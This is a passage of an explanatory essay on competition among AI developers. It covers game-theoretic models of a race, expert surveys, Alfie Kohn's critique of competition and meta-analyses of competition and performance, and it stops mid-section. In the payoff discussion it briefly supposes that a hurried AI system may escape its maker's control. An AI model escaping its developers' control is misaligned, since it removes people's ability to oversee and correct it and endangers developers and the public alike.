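# Competition between AI developers: whether a race is avoidable, and the case against competitive framing

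## What an AI race is, and the four claims in dispute

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build the most capable artificial intelligence, in which arriving first brings a large reward. Many researchers, and many people in the industry, think such a race reduces the safety margin, meaning the time, testing and safeguards that a developer puts between building a system and relying on it. Others think the race does little harm, or that it does harm but nobody can stop it. The question became practical in September 2026, when the heads of several leading companies called for a slower pace. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* listed competition at home and abroad among the main obstacles.

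As of late 2026, three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest public systems, and Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI are trying to catch up. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) points out that China has dozens of developers rather than a few champions. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are among the better known. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) writes that the lag may now be nine months as US export controls take effect. The Trump administration openly intends to win the race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet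 appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

### Competition with and without a finish line

A race is a competition in which the prize goes to whoever finishes first. The word "competition" is broader, and the writer Alfie Kohn, for one, applies it to any arrangement in which one party can succeed only if another fails. Two bakeries on one street compete for the same customers, but neither gains much by opening a month before the other. Inventors seeking the same patent are in a race, because whoever files first takes the patent and a slower inventor with an equally good design gets nothing.

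How closely AI development resembles a race depends on the prize. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe it as increasingly a winner-take-all contest, because early arrivals gain market share, talent, data and a say in industry standards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set a stricter test. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. In their account, an actor is racing to AGI if it makes its decisions mainly to get there before others and if some end state would settle the contest. They note that countries compete over economic growth but are not in a GDP race. The only end state they consider plausible for AI is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate everyone else.

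In 2025 they said that, by that test, a race to AGI had not begun. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between rival labs and countries, and many advanced models were free to download. The looser sense requires only a large commercial reward for being early, and in that sense it is hard to deny that the companies are racing. Some of the disagreement over whether "the AI race" is real comes from people using "race" in both senses.

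### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about racing usually contain four separate claims:

- AI developers compete with one another.
- Their competition shortens safety margins.
- Developers and governments can avoid this.
- Competitive framing, which means describing AI development as a contest that one side wins and the other loses, makes matters worse.

Even careful research can combine these claims. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate the danger from "competitive dynamics", which they defined as developers or states racing for advantage and so "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". An expert who believed that companies compete fiercely but still test thoroughly would have to give the item a low score, as would an expert who saw no fierce competition.

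Hardly anyone disputes that AI developers compete, but this does not by itself show that they cut safety. Drug companies compete intensely and gain from reaching the market early, yet Grey and Segerie find that races to the bottom, in which rivals lower their standards in turn so as not to fall behind, are rare among them. Regulators can refuse a drug, courts can award damages, and doctors prefer proven medicines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change how competition affects safety. Whether they do so in AI is an empirical question.

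Other people accept that competition endangers safety but deny that anyone can do much about it. They argue that if one firm slows down, a rival will press ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) attributes versions of this argument to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. Applied to states, it becomes an argument against any moratorium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

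A person can accept some of these claims without accepting them all. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts that racing is dangerous and that people can restrain it, but he keeps much of the competitive framing. He wants the industry to practise pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He also wants the democracies to stay as far ahead of China as they can, because the size of their lead limits how much they can slow down. Zilan Qian objects to this combination in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, got no clear answer, and expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating speed.

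The claim about framing is the most independent of the four. Even if no race exists yet, talk of one could start it by convincing a rival that it must hurry, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of a self-fulfilling prophecy on these grounds. But if the prize alone drives real companies, a change of vocabulary would not slow them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that race hard without any rhetoric about China.

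### Two versions of the same choice

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers the most precise way to state the dispute over whether a race is avoidable. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to be careful or fast. The numbers are invented and represent how well each developer does, counting everything it cares about. A's result comes first in each pair.

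| Choices | If racing alone is a triumph | If racing alone may also harm the racer |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A fast, B careful | 4, 1 | 2.5, 1 |
| A careful, B fast | 1, 4 | 1, 2.5 |
| Both fast | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the middle column, if B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both racing is its only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which neither party gains by changing its own choice alone.

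Even if A fully trusts B's promise to be careful, A does better by racing. Changing the payoffs can remove this incentive, for instance through a rule that binds every developer at once and penalizes racing. In this table, any penalty larger than 1 makes care the better choice in every case.

The right-hand column differs only in dropping the assumption that a lone racer is sure to benefit from winning. A hurried system may escape its maker's control, and Roussel and colleagues stress that this threatens the developer as much as its rival. This lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5, so the best reply to a careful rival is now to be careful (3 against 2.5). The best reply to a fast rival is still to race (2 against 1). Mutual care and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria. This is an assurance game, also known as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it trusts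 the other to show restraint too.

Suppose A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*. A's average payoff is then 1 + 2*p* from care and 2 + 0.5*p* from racing, so care is better only if *p* is above two thirds, which is a lot of confidence to have in a competitor. The threshold falls as racing alone gets worse. If the lone racer's payoff is 1.5, it is 40 percent. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China is a trust dilemma, uses much starker payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state it leaves behind gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will is better than one in nine. The paper therefore concludes that inspections could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement, though this depends heavily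 on valuing mutual restraint at 10.

### Which table fits AI

Much of the dispute over racing is about which column describes the real situation. The number that matters most is what a developer gets by racing alone, but it is easy to argue about a different one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin from a prisoner's dilemma much like the one above, with 0 in place of 1 for the party left behind. They first argue that a mutual race would be far more dangerous than its supporters admit, and lower its value from 2 to 1. This change alone makes the outcome worse but doesn't alter anyone's choice, because racing is still better whatever the rival does.

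They doubt that the winner would gain lasting dominance, since rivals might steal its models, sabotage its data centres or follow closely enough behind to keep their independence. They therefore lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. But this tie only weakly supports restraint. Racing now does as well as restraint if the rival is restrained and still does better if the rival races, so the slightest doubt about the rival favours racing. In a real assurance game, the lone racer must do worse than it would under mutual restraint.

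One reason to doubt that it would is shared hazard, a risk of disaster that one developer's speed creates for all developers. Imagine three equally valuable companies, one of which can gain a lead by adding three percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. It weighs the lead against its own expected loss, but doesn't count the equal losses of its two rivals or the losses of the public. Hurrying can therefore make sense for that company even when the added risk makes it a bad choice for the group. Gan's model depends on this gap between the risk a lab causes and the part it bears.

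Both columns could be right at different levels of danger. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that adjust their speed over time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Of the two patterns, racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low. Both can be equilibria in a middle range, and only pacing is when the hazard is high. Roussel and colleagues model two states and add a case that a symmetrical table leaves out, in which the leader prefers to pause but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. This case is relevant because the United States leads China.

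What each side says matters more in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, A races whatever it believes about B, so statements can do little to change its choice. In the assurance game, A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back, and a government that announces its intention to win gives its rival a reason to lower that estimate. Beliefs about the payoffs matter too, because leaders who are convinced they are in a prisoner's dilemma will race even if they are actually in an assurance game.

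### What the different kinds of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence can address all four claims. Formal models show what follows from given payoffs and help catch bad inferences, but the payoffs have to come from outside the model. Gan, for example, sets the strength of the contest so that the labs in the model put half of their computing power into capability research. The model can then help estimate what a common rule would change, but it isn't evidence that actual labs are racing that hard, because Gan assumed that intensity.

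Experiments add evidence of how real people decide, within a game the experimenter has designed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each per round if both choose the unsafe option and 1 each if both play safe, so there is no dilemma within a single round. The dilemma appears only over the whole game, where two players who always play safe expect 59 each and two who never do expect 68 each, before accounting for the chance of losing everything. Safe play is better for the pair once that chance passes about 13 percent. Such a study can show what pushes people towards the unsafe choice under these conditions, but not whether a company's board faces anything similar. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that language models follow more extreme policies than people in the same kind of game, which makes them a poor substitute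 for human players.

Saeri and colleagues surveyed a panel of experts, who rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5, level with the top-rated risk. The panel put the chance that these dynamics cause catastrophic harm within five years at 16.6 percent if nobody takes new precautions. Saeri and colleagues say that such figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The figures are reason to take the problem seriously, but they don't reliably show how large it is.

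Companies' conduct is the most direct evidence on the question, but it is also the hardest to interpret. If a company cuts a month of testing just after a rival's release, it may be reacting to the rival, or it may have finished the tests or run short of money. Nobody can observe how the same company would have acted without competitors. Records are also limited. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds only limited evidence on how well developers' risk management works in practice, partly because of a lack of incident reporting and monitoring.

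Studies of competition in classrooms and workplaces, on which Kohn relies, can test the general belief that rivalry brings out people's best work, but they involve no shared hazard. Other industries sometimes do, and they can show which institutions maintained safety standards under commercial pressure, though AI may lack those institutions. One clear historical case of rivals holding back from a technology they both wanted is enough to refute the view that rivals never do, but even a long list of races run to the end would not prove that the next one is inevitable.

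## Alfie Kohn's argument against competition

In *No Contest* (1986, revised 1992), Alfie Kohn, an American writer on education and parenting, attacks the belief that people do their best work when they compete. He draws on hundreds of studies to argue that any win-lose arrangement is undesirable and that institutions should change to do without it.

### Rules that require a loser

Kohn defines competition as a situation arranged so that one party can succeed only if another fails. *Notes on "No contest"*, a reader's summary of the book, gives his term for this as "mutually exclusive goal attainment". He calls such an arrangement structural competition, as distinct from intentional competition, which is a person's wish to beat others. Either can occur without the other. A job applicant may wish the other applicants well but can still get the job only if they don't. A jogger may try to overtake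 every stranger in the park even though nobody is keeping score.

Kohn uses tennis as an example in *Fun & Fitness Without Competition* (1990). Two players may be good friends, but the rules require each to hit the ball where the other can't reach it. He also uses musical chairs, in which each round has one chair too few and the child left standing is out. Terry Orlick, a sports psychologist, still removed chairs each round but changed the goal, so that the children had to fit everyone onto the chairs that remained. Chairs are just as scarce in Orlick's version, so the usual rule against sharing them must be what makes the children rivals.

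Kohn recognises two alternatives to competition. In cooperation, one person can succeed only if the others do. In independent work, one person's result has no effect on anyone else's, as when a runner tries to beat her own time from last week. Giving up competition therefore doesn't mean giving up standards or effort.

He calls "healthy competition" a contradiction in terms because he thinks the harm comes from the structure of competition, in which somebody has to fail even if people compete in moderation and in good spirit. In *Is Competition Ever Appropriate in a Cooperative Classroom?* (1993) he likens competition to lead paint, which is unsafe to eat in any amount, and contrasts it with sweets, which do harm only in excess. The comparison explains his claim but doesn't support it. His definition of competition doesn't mention harm, so "healthy competition" is not a contradiction in the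 way "married bachelor" is. Whether every win-lose arrangement does damage is a question of fact. Kohn allows something close to an exception in a magazine article for managers, also called *No Contest* (1987), where he writes that a temporary contest can sometimes motivate people adequately for simple, rote tasks.

### Is competition human nature?

In *No Contest*, Kohn argues against four beliefs about competition: that it is part of human nature, that it makes people more productive, that it is more enjoyable than the alternatives, and that it builds character. He starts with human nature because if people could not help competing, there would be little point in asking whether they should.

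Kohn puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who claims that competition is part of human nature, because such a claim covers every culture and every period. He finds that most authors simply assert it. Harvey Ruben, who wrote a self-help book about competing, claimed that there is a competitive code in our chromosomes. Ruben also counted almost everything as competition, even a small child waiting while its mother looks after a sibling, so no observation could refute his claim.

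Kohn thinks arguments from biology often confuse two senses of "competition." Biologists may use the word when one species outlasts another in a habitat, whether or not the two ever fought over anything. This doesn't show that animals have a drive to defeat one another, let alone that people do. Kohn cites the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who pointed out that organisms can also leave more offspring by cooperating.

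His positive evidence comes from experiments with children and from anthropology. Gerald Sagotsky and colleagues at Adelphi University trained 118 pairs of first- to third-grade pupils to cooperate in classroom games. About seven weeks later, a different experimenter gave the pupils a new game and found that the training had carried over, especially among the older ones. Among the Zuni, a Native American people, the winner of a ceremonial four-mile race received no special recognition, and the community discouraged repeat winners from running again. In a 1937 survey of small societies, the anthropologist Margaret Mead and her colleagues found wealthy peoples who competed and poor ones who cooperated. Mead concluded that whether people compete depends more on how their society is organised than on the scarcity of what they want.

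This evidence refutes the strict claim that people always compete, since a few exceptions are enough. But it shows little about how people will behave inside an institution that rewards them for winning, and Kohn grants that competition may be indispensable to some Western institutions, such as capitalism. The children's games have a similar limit. In several of them, the players could collect the most prizes only by cooperating, so the American and Israeli city children who went on competing won fewer prizes than they could have. Such games can reveal a habit of rivalry, but not how people behave when competing benefits them.

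### Productivity, enjoyment and character

Kohn's central point about productivity is that doing well and beating others are different aims. He argues that trying to beat others gets in the way of doing well because the prospect of losing makes people anxious, rivals don't share ideas or skills, and focusing on winning distracts people from the work.

One of his examples is a study by the sociologist Peter Blau, who compared two groups of interviewers at a public employment agency. Members of one group competed to fill vacancies, while members of the other told one another about every vacancy. The cooperating group filled significantly more jobs, but the shared information may explain this as much as the lack of rivalry does. To measure the harm that competition does by itself, researchers need to compare competitors with people who neither compete nor cooperate.

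In *The Case Against Competition* (1987), Kohn describes an experiment in which the psychologist Teresa Amabile asked children to make "silly collages", some in competition for prizes and some not. Seven artists rated the competing children's collages less creative. Most of Kohn's other evidence on productivity comes from classroom comparisons, in which cooperation outperforms competition far more often than the reverse.

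Kohn's argument about enjoyment is weaker. He argues that exercise, teamwork and a sense of challenge don't require an opponent, and that people who say they prefer contests may never have tried anything else. When Orlick taught a group of children games without losers, all of the girls and two thirds of the boys preferred them. This is evidence that many children like such games once they know them, but it also suggests that some boys still didn't prefer them after trying both kinds.

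As for character, Kohn argues that competition makes self-esteem depend on how many people one has beaten. Most people lose most contests, and a winner soon needs another win to feel good again. He recalls that when someone in a television audience asked a seven-year-old tennis champion how losing felt, the child answered "Ashamed". He also cites studies that found competitive children less empathetic and less generous than others. These studies don't establish that competition is the cause, because ungenerous children may be more drawn to competing. Kohn also writes that it would be irrational to trust somebody who gains from your failure, an argument that depends less on such data.

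### Changing the rules

Kohn attributes cheating and hostility to the structure of the game, though people tend to blame the individuals involved. If winning is what counts, he argues, cheating may be the logical outcome, and appeals to sportsmanship only limit the damage. In *Cooperative Games*, Kohn (2022) therefore calls structural reform far more promising than trying to change the attitudes of millions of individuals, and adds that it needn't wait for a transformation of society.

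For Kohn, cooperation in a workplace means giving a group a common goal and common resources, so that its members succeed or fail together. Telling people that they are on the same side isn't enough. He also argues that it doesn't help to build cooperative teams and then make them compete with one another, because hostility and secrecy return between the teams. Colleagues can and should disagree, he says, as long as they are looking for the best solution and not trying to win the argument.

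Kohn's argument is strongest where someone has imposed the scarcity and could remove it. A teacher who grades on a curve, for example, chooses to limit how many pupils can get the top mark. The argument is weaker where rivals want something that only one of them can have, whatever the rules. Two candidates cannot both hold the same post, and two firms cannot both be first with an invention, even if they come to see each other as partners.

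Mead's survey gives Kohn part of an answer, since scarcity alone does not determine how people divide what there is. An employer could rotate the post or narrow the gap in pay, which would make losing less harmful. But such changes require someone with authority over all the rivals, like the teacher, parent or manager in Kohn's main examples. He offers much less on competition between corporations, which he describes as "for better or worse, central to our economic system".

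Critics have objected to the definition as well as to the evidence. Kirkpatrick (2007), in *Healthy and Unhealthy Competition*, argues that the aim in a market is to do well, and that beating someone is only a consequence. Human Kinetics, the publisher of *True Competition*, presents that book as a challenge to Kohn that finds fault with how people understand and conduct competition, not with competition itself. Kohn's distinction between structure and intention answers part of Kirkpatrick's objection, because a structure can produce losers whom nobody set out to beat. A more serious difficulty is that several firms in one market can prosper together. Markets are often only partly win-lose, and Kohn's definition doesn't allow for degrees.

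### Competition between nations

Kohn comes closest to discussing rivalry between states when he writes about schools. In *Competition vs. Excellence* (1991), he argued that President George H. W. Bush's education plan confused excellence with beating people. *Against 'Competitiveness'* (2007) extends this criticism and objects to judging schools by what they do for a country's place in the global economy.

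Part of that objection is factual. Kohn reports that countries' average test scores have little correlation with their economic vigour, and he cites the economists Paul Krugman and David Gordon, who doubted that one country must fail for another to succeed. He also argues that a ranking shows only relative performance, so pupils in the top country may be doing badly and those in the bottom country may be doing well. In his view, people who care mainly about rank end up treating other countries' progress as bad news. He cites an essay whose author reported that American pupils had improved at mathematics but called the situation "disturbing" because children abroad were doing well too.

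Kohn's argument is persuasive about education, since a child who learns algebra in one country takes nothing from a child in another. It is less persuasive about military power, where one state's gain can reduce another's security. AI can have both kinds of effect, since a medicine discovered with a Chinese model can cure American patients, but a better system for breaking into computer networks may leave the other side worse off. Whether Kohn's criticism applies to national AI policy therefore depends on what the two governments are competing for.

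### From Kohn to AI companies

*No Contest* does not discuss AI companies, and no author appears to have applied it to them. Kohn does discuss them briefly in *The Chatbot in the Classroom, the Forklift at the Gym* (2025), an essay against using chatbots in schools. He writes that even the possibility of an extinction-level threat will not deter the companies, because each is more afraid of losing market share to its rivals than of the danger they are creating together. This is a structural explanation, but he gives it in passing and offers no evidence for it. Applying the book's argument to AI companies is therefore an inference, and it depends on how far they are in structural competition.

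*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) predicts that AI companies will probably end up in a race. According to the paper, racing lowers investment in responsible development, and how much depends on how close the race is and what each position is worth. Only one company can be first, but a company that comes second may still do very well, so AI companies fit Kohn's definition of competition more closely when the winner gets a larger share of the rewards.

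Kohn's argument about productivity applies most clearly to AI developers. Companies don't feel anxiety, though their staff may, but they have reasons to keep ideas from one another, so one may spend months on a safety problem that another has already solved. They may also pursue a higher score on a public test at the expense of reliability, and so win without doing well. Stanford Graduate School of Business (1999) describes contests inside organisations that harmed the losing units and the organisation's other stakeholders. When a hazard is shared, others likewise bear the harm from one party's victory.

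But this evidence comes from rivalry between people or units within organisations, so it doesn't show how rivalry between firms affects the speed of their work. If competition damages complex work as much as Kohn believes, racing companies might make slower progress, the opposite of what most critics of the race fear. Perhaps rivalry speeds up the work the market rewards and harms the rest, but that is a claim about incentives, which studies of schoolchildren can't test.

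Kohn's argument about human nature matters only to people who think that AI companies race out of instinct. Most people who call the race inevitable point to the payoffs, which would be the same for executives with no wish to beat anyone. But Kohn also cites a finding that is relevant to their argument. The psychologists Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski found that cooperative people realise that others may be either cooperative or competitive, while competitive people believe that nearly everyone is competitive. A competitive executive would therefore underestimate the chance that a rival will hold back, and in an assurance game that mistake can be enough to start a race that neither side wanted.

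Kohn's points about enjoyment and self-esteem concern individuals and don't carry over to companies, but his point about trust does. If one company gains from another's failure, each has a reason to doubt the other's promises, so an agreement between them would need a way to check that both are keeping it.

Kohn's remedy also applies to AI, though it is harder to carry out. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) complains, much as Kohn might, that the AI race leads competitors to see one another as enemies. It proposes dropping the division into in-groups and out-groups and reframing the race as global cooperation. By Kohn's reasoning, a change of outlook would not be enough, because the reward for finishing first would remain. Somebody would have to reduce that reward or impose a common rule on every developer. A teacher can stop holding spelling bees, but among AI companies only a government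 or an agreement between the companies could do the equivalent, and between the United States and China only an agreement could.

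## What studies of competition and performance found

Most of the evidence Kohn cites on productivity compares competition with cooperation, so it doesn't show how much harm competition does by itself. Since 1981, several teams of psychologists have done meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and some of these analyses also included people who worked alone. They found that people usually do better when they cooperate than when they compete, but that people who compete do about as well on average as people who work alone.

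### Cooperating, competing and working alone

David and Roger Johnson, who study cooperative learning at the University of Minnesota, published the best-known of these analyses with three colleagues in 1981. Earlier reviewers had disagreed, partly because each picked a small set of studies. One reviewer concluded from ten studies that competition raised achievement more than cooperation did. Another concluded from 27 that cooperation did better, but only when the cooperating groups also competed with each other. The 1981 team tried to include every relevant study and found 122, dating from 1924 to 1981.

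For each comparison, the team calculated an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. An effect size of 0.78 means the average person in the better group outperforms about 78 percent of the other group. Johnson and Johnson (1984) report the results below in *The Impact of Cooperative, Competitive, and Individualistic Experiences*. "Competing teams" are groups whose members cooperate to beat other groups.

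| Comparison | Average effect size (positive favours the first) | Number of effect sizes | Findings for the first / no difference / for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation and competition | 0.78 | 70 | 65 / 36 / 8 |
| Cooperation and working alone | 0.78 | 104 | 108 / 42 / 6 |
| Competing teams and working alone | 0.50 | 20 | 20 / 10 / 1 |
| Competing teams and individual competition | 0.37 | 16 | 19 / 22 / 3 |
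| Cooperation and competing teams | 0.00 | 9 | 4 / 6 / 3 |
| Competition and working alone | 0.03 | 48 | 9 / 38 / 12 |

Cooperation had the advantage at all ages, in all subjects, and on tasks as different as solving verbal problems, remembering facts and performing physical skills, but not on rote decoding and correcting. In an earlier review, the Johnsons had found that people produced more under competition on simple, mechanical tasks they had already mastered, which resembles Kohn's exception for rote work. Their later classroom experiments did not support this finding, and by 1984 they knew of no kind of task on which cooperation did worse.

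Kohn holds that competition itself does damage, which the first row of the table is not enough to show. The last row gives little support for this claim. If rivalry were very harmful, people working alone should have clearly outperformed competitors, and they didn't. Cooperation's large advantage therefore probably comes mostly from what cooperation adds, such as help and shared information. But the last row is also evidence against the view that competition brings out people's best work.

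Kohn also warned against building cooperative teams and then setting them against one another, but on average such teams achieved as much as teams with no rivals. That average comes from only nine effect sizes, which varied a good deal. But when the Johnsons pooled studies of how much participants liked one another, they found more liking under cooperation without rival teams, with an average effect size of 1.10. The 12 effect sizes in that average varied even more. Comparing teams with and without rivals is closer to the situation of AI developers than comparing two pupils is, because a company is a cooperating team that competes with other teams.

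The psychologists J. L. Cotton and M. S. Cook soon objected to the 1981 conclusions, arguing that the effect of cooperating or competing depends on the situation, so a single average can mislead. In *Separating ideology from currently available data* (1982), the 1981 team re-examined its data and concluded that they did not support this emphasis on the situation. The team's own figures leave some room for doubt, because the effect sizes for cooperation against competition had a standard deviation of 0.99, larger than their average. Small samples would produce part of that spread, but it is wide enough that the average is a poor guide to what to expect in any one classroom or workplace.

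The Johnsons later gave more weight to the form of competition. In *Does competition enhance or inhibit motor performance*, Stanne, Johnson and Johnson (1999) pooled studies of physical skills and divided the contests into win-lose or "zero-sum", "appropriate" and unclear. They also separated tasks that people can do independently from tasks in which each person needs the others' actions. The Johnsons call a contest appropriate if it has clear rules, everybody has a reasonable chance and winning doesn't matter much. The form of the contest mattered for performance, which is hard to reconcile with Kohn's comparison of competition to lead paint. A defender of Kohn could reply that a contest in which winning hardly matters lacks most of what he objects to.

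### Two effects that cancel out

Murayama and Elliot (2012), in *The competition–performance relation*, tried to explain why research on competition is so inconsistent. Their first meta-analysis found no noteworthy link between competition and performance. Craig (2021), in *The Influence of Impression Formation*, reports that it covered 179 studies, of which 65 were about competitiveness as a personality trait and 33 about how competitive people thought their surroundings were. Only the other 81 looked at structural competition, the kind Kohn attacks, and the link was negligible there too.

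Murayama and Elliot think that competition has two opposing effects on performance. It leads people to try to do better than others (performance-approach goals), which improves their work, and to try not to do worse than others (performance-avoidance goals), which harms it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that competition strengthens both kinds of goal by 0.4 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation adds 0.2 to performance for approach goals and subtracts 0.2 for avoidance goals. The effects are then +0.08 and −0.08, which cancel out even though competition has changed how everyone works.

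A second meta-analysis and three new studies supported this pattern. In one of the studies, students practiced solving anagrams for five minutes. The experimenters then told some of them that they were competing against the other person in the room and would learn who had won, while the rest just did another set. The two groups solved about as many anagrams on average, but students with stronger approach goals did better and those with stronger avoidance goals did worse.

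This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that competition has no effect on average. The experimenters chose who competed but not which goals the students adopted. Students who expected to do badly may have worried more about losing, in which case their goals would partly reflect poor performance rather than cause it. The researchers tried to allow for this by asking students how competent they felt. Craig repeated the anagram task online with 150 participants and reproduced the model only in part.

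If the explanation is right, the average combines gains for some people with losses for others, and it matters in practice who gains and who loses. *Gender and Performance Under Competitive Pressure* (Gardiner and Markowsky, 2025) pooled 70 experiments with about 32,000 participants, many of whom did a task first for ordinary pay and then in a tournament. Men scored 4.5 percent higher overall, but the gap did not widen under competition, which does not support the common belief that women "choke" under competitive pressure while men improve.

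Skill and status seem to matter more. Grad, Riedl and Kilduff (2025), in *When Rivalry Backfires*, studied programming contests among 16,846 software developers. The contests assigned opponents at random, which let the researchers isolate the effect of facing old rivals. Coders performed better against rivals on average, but those who were less skilled or in danger of losing status performed worse. Programming contests are much closer to AI work than classrooms are. But every coder in the data was competing, so the study measures the effect of past rivalry within a contest and doesn't show how the same people would have performed without competition.

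*Rivalry and performance* (2022), a meta-analysis of 18 papers with 26,215 observations, also found that rivalry is associated with better performance. The link was more robust between individuals than between groups. For groups, it was positive and significant only in sport and in raising donations, so the meta-analysis offers little evidence that a company's staff write better software because they have a familiar rival.

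### Critics who accept part of Kohn's case

Some of Kohn's critics accept his findings for only some types of competition. Kirkpatrick accepts them for defensive competition, in which anxious people need to defeat others to feel secure, and for bureaucratic competition, in which people compete for favours from officials. His example of the latter is licensed professionals who put effort into keeping unlicensed rivals out of the market instead of improving their own work. He thinks Kohn filled his book with cases of these two types and then wrongly blamed economic competition, in which a firm wins customers by serving them well.

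Kirkpatrick offers no data for this division, and the meta-analyses don't sort contests in his way. The distinction is still useful for AI companies, which compete both in the way he admires, such as by making a more reliable model, and in the way he doesn't, such as by lobbying for rules to hamper rivals. But his defence of economic competition assumes that the people who buy a bad product are the ones who suffer from it, and a shared hazard also harms people who didn't buy the product.

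### From individuals to firms

A firm can compete in the same sense as a person. Arora-Jonsson and colleagues define competition as a relationship centred on something scarce and desired, and apply the definition to both individuals and organisations. The psychological findings are harder to apply to firms, because they depend on fear of failure, status and other things that only people have.

These findings may still matter through the people in charge. Elliot, Jury and Murayama (2018), in *Trait and perceived environmental competitiveness in achievement situations*, asked 387 students in a psychology class how much they enjoyed competing and how competitive the class was. Students who were one standard deviation more competitive rated the class 0.28 standard deviations more competitive. This fits the older finding, which Kohn cites, that competitive people expect others to be competitive.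 The result may not apply to executives, partly because a board has more information about its rivals than a student has about a class.

Markets can also raise average quality without any supplier improving, because customers can move from bad suppliers to good ones. Failing firms can close, and their staff can go to better ones. No classroom experiment includes this effect, since every participant stays to the end. Competition could therefore greatly improve an industry even if experiments find that it does nothing for the average participant.

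The benefits of cooperation don't carry over straightforwardly from classrooms to firms either. Pupils who help each other learn don't harm anyone outside the group, but rival firms that cooperate on prices make their customers pay more, which is why competition law forbids it. The classroom results apply better when firms share knowledge, for instance if two AI developers exchange methods for finding dangerous behaviour in their models. Each would benefit in much the same way as pupils who explain a problem to one another, though each also has reasons to keep its ideas from a rival.

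### Prices, innovation and the inverted U

Economists argue that competition lowers prices and pushes firms to improve, whether or not pressure makes people work harder. A firm with no rivals can charge well above its costs. If a rival appears, each can win customers by undercutting the other, until prices are close to costs. To earn higher profits, a firm then has to make the product more cheaply or offer something its rivals can't.

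Aghion and colleagues (2005) argue in *Competition and Innovation* that innovation first rises with competition and then falls, forming an inverted U. The effect depends on how close the firms are in technology. Two firms with equally good technology earn little if they compete hard, so each has a strong reason to get ahead. A firm that is far behind has less to gain from catching up, because hard competition would remove most of the profit. Where competition is mild, firms tend to stay level, and adding competition makes them innovate more. Where it is already intense, one firm soon gets ahead, so more industries consist of a leader and a discouraged follower, and further competition reduces innovation.

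Aghion and colleagues tested this on British firms between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were, and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later inventors cited them. The data followed the inverted-U curve they expected. The result may not be general, since *The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (Hashmi, 2013) found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers. The evidence on hospitals is also disputed. *Economic studies showing positive competition effects on hospital performance* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012) defends research in which hospitals with competitors improved compared with local monopolies, against critics who think it overlooked other causes.

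AI prices are at least consistent with the economists' case. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents within 18 months.

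Competition is probably part of the reason prices have fallen, because developers know that customers can switch to a cheaper model. But better chips and more efficient models would have lowered a monopolist's costs too, and a monopolist would have had its own reasons to look for them. To estimate the effect of competition, we would need to know how much of each saving developers would have kept if customers had no alternative, which nobody has observed.

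The leading AI companies are close together, and under the inverted-U theory this is the situation in which Aghion and colleagues expect competition to speed up innovation. Kohn's view that rivalry damages complex work suggested that racing companies might make slower progress, but neither the economic theory nor the meta-analyses give much reason to expect that. The theory is only a rough guide here, since thin profit margins are not the same as a large reward for arriving first. If it does apply, people can accept that competition speeds up innovation and still worry about the race. Economists who count patents treat each one as a gain, but faster progress in AI capabilities is a gain only as long as safety work keeps up with it.

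### Performance and risk to others

Nearly all of these studies measure how well people or firms perform, but whether competition shortens safety margins is about how much risk they impose on others. They can perform well while imposing a lot of risk. Two psychological studies come closer to addressing this question.

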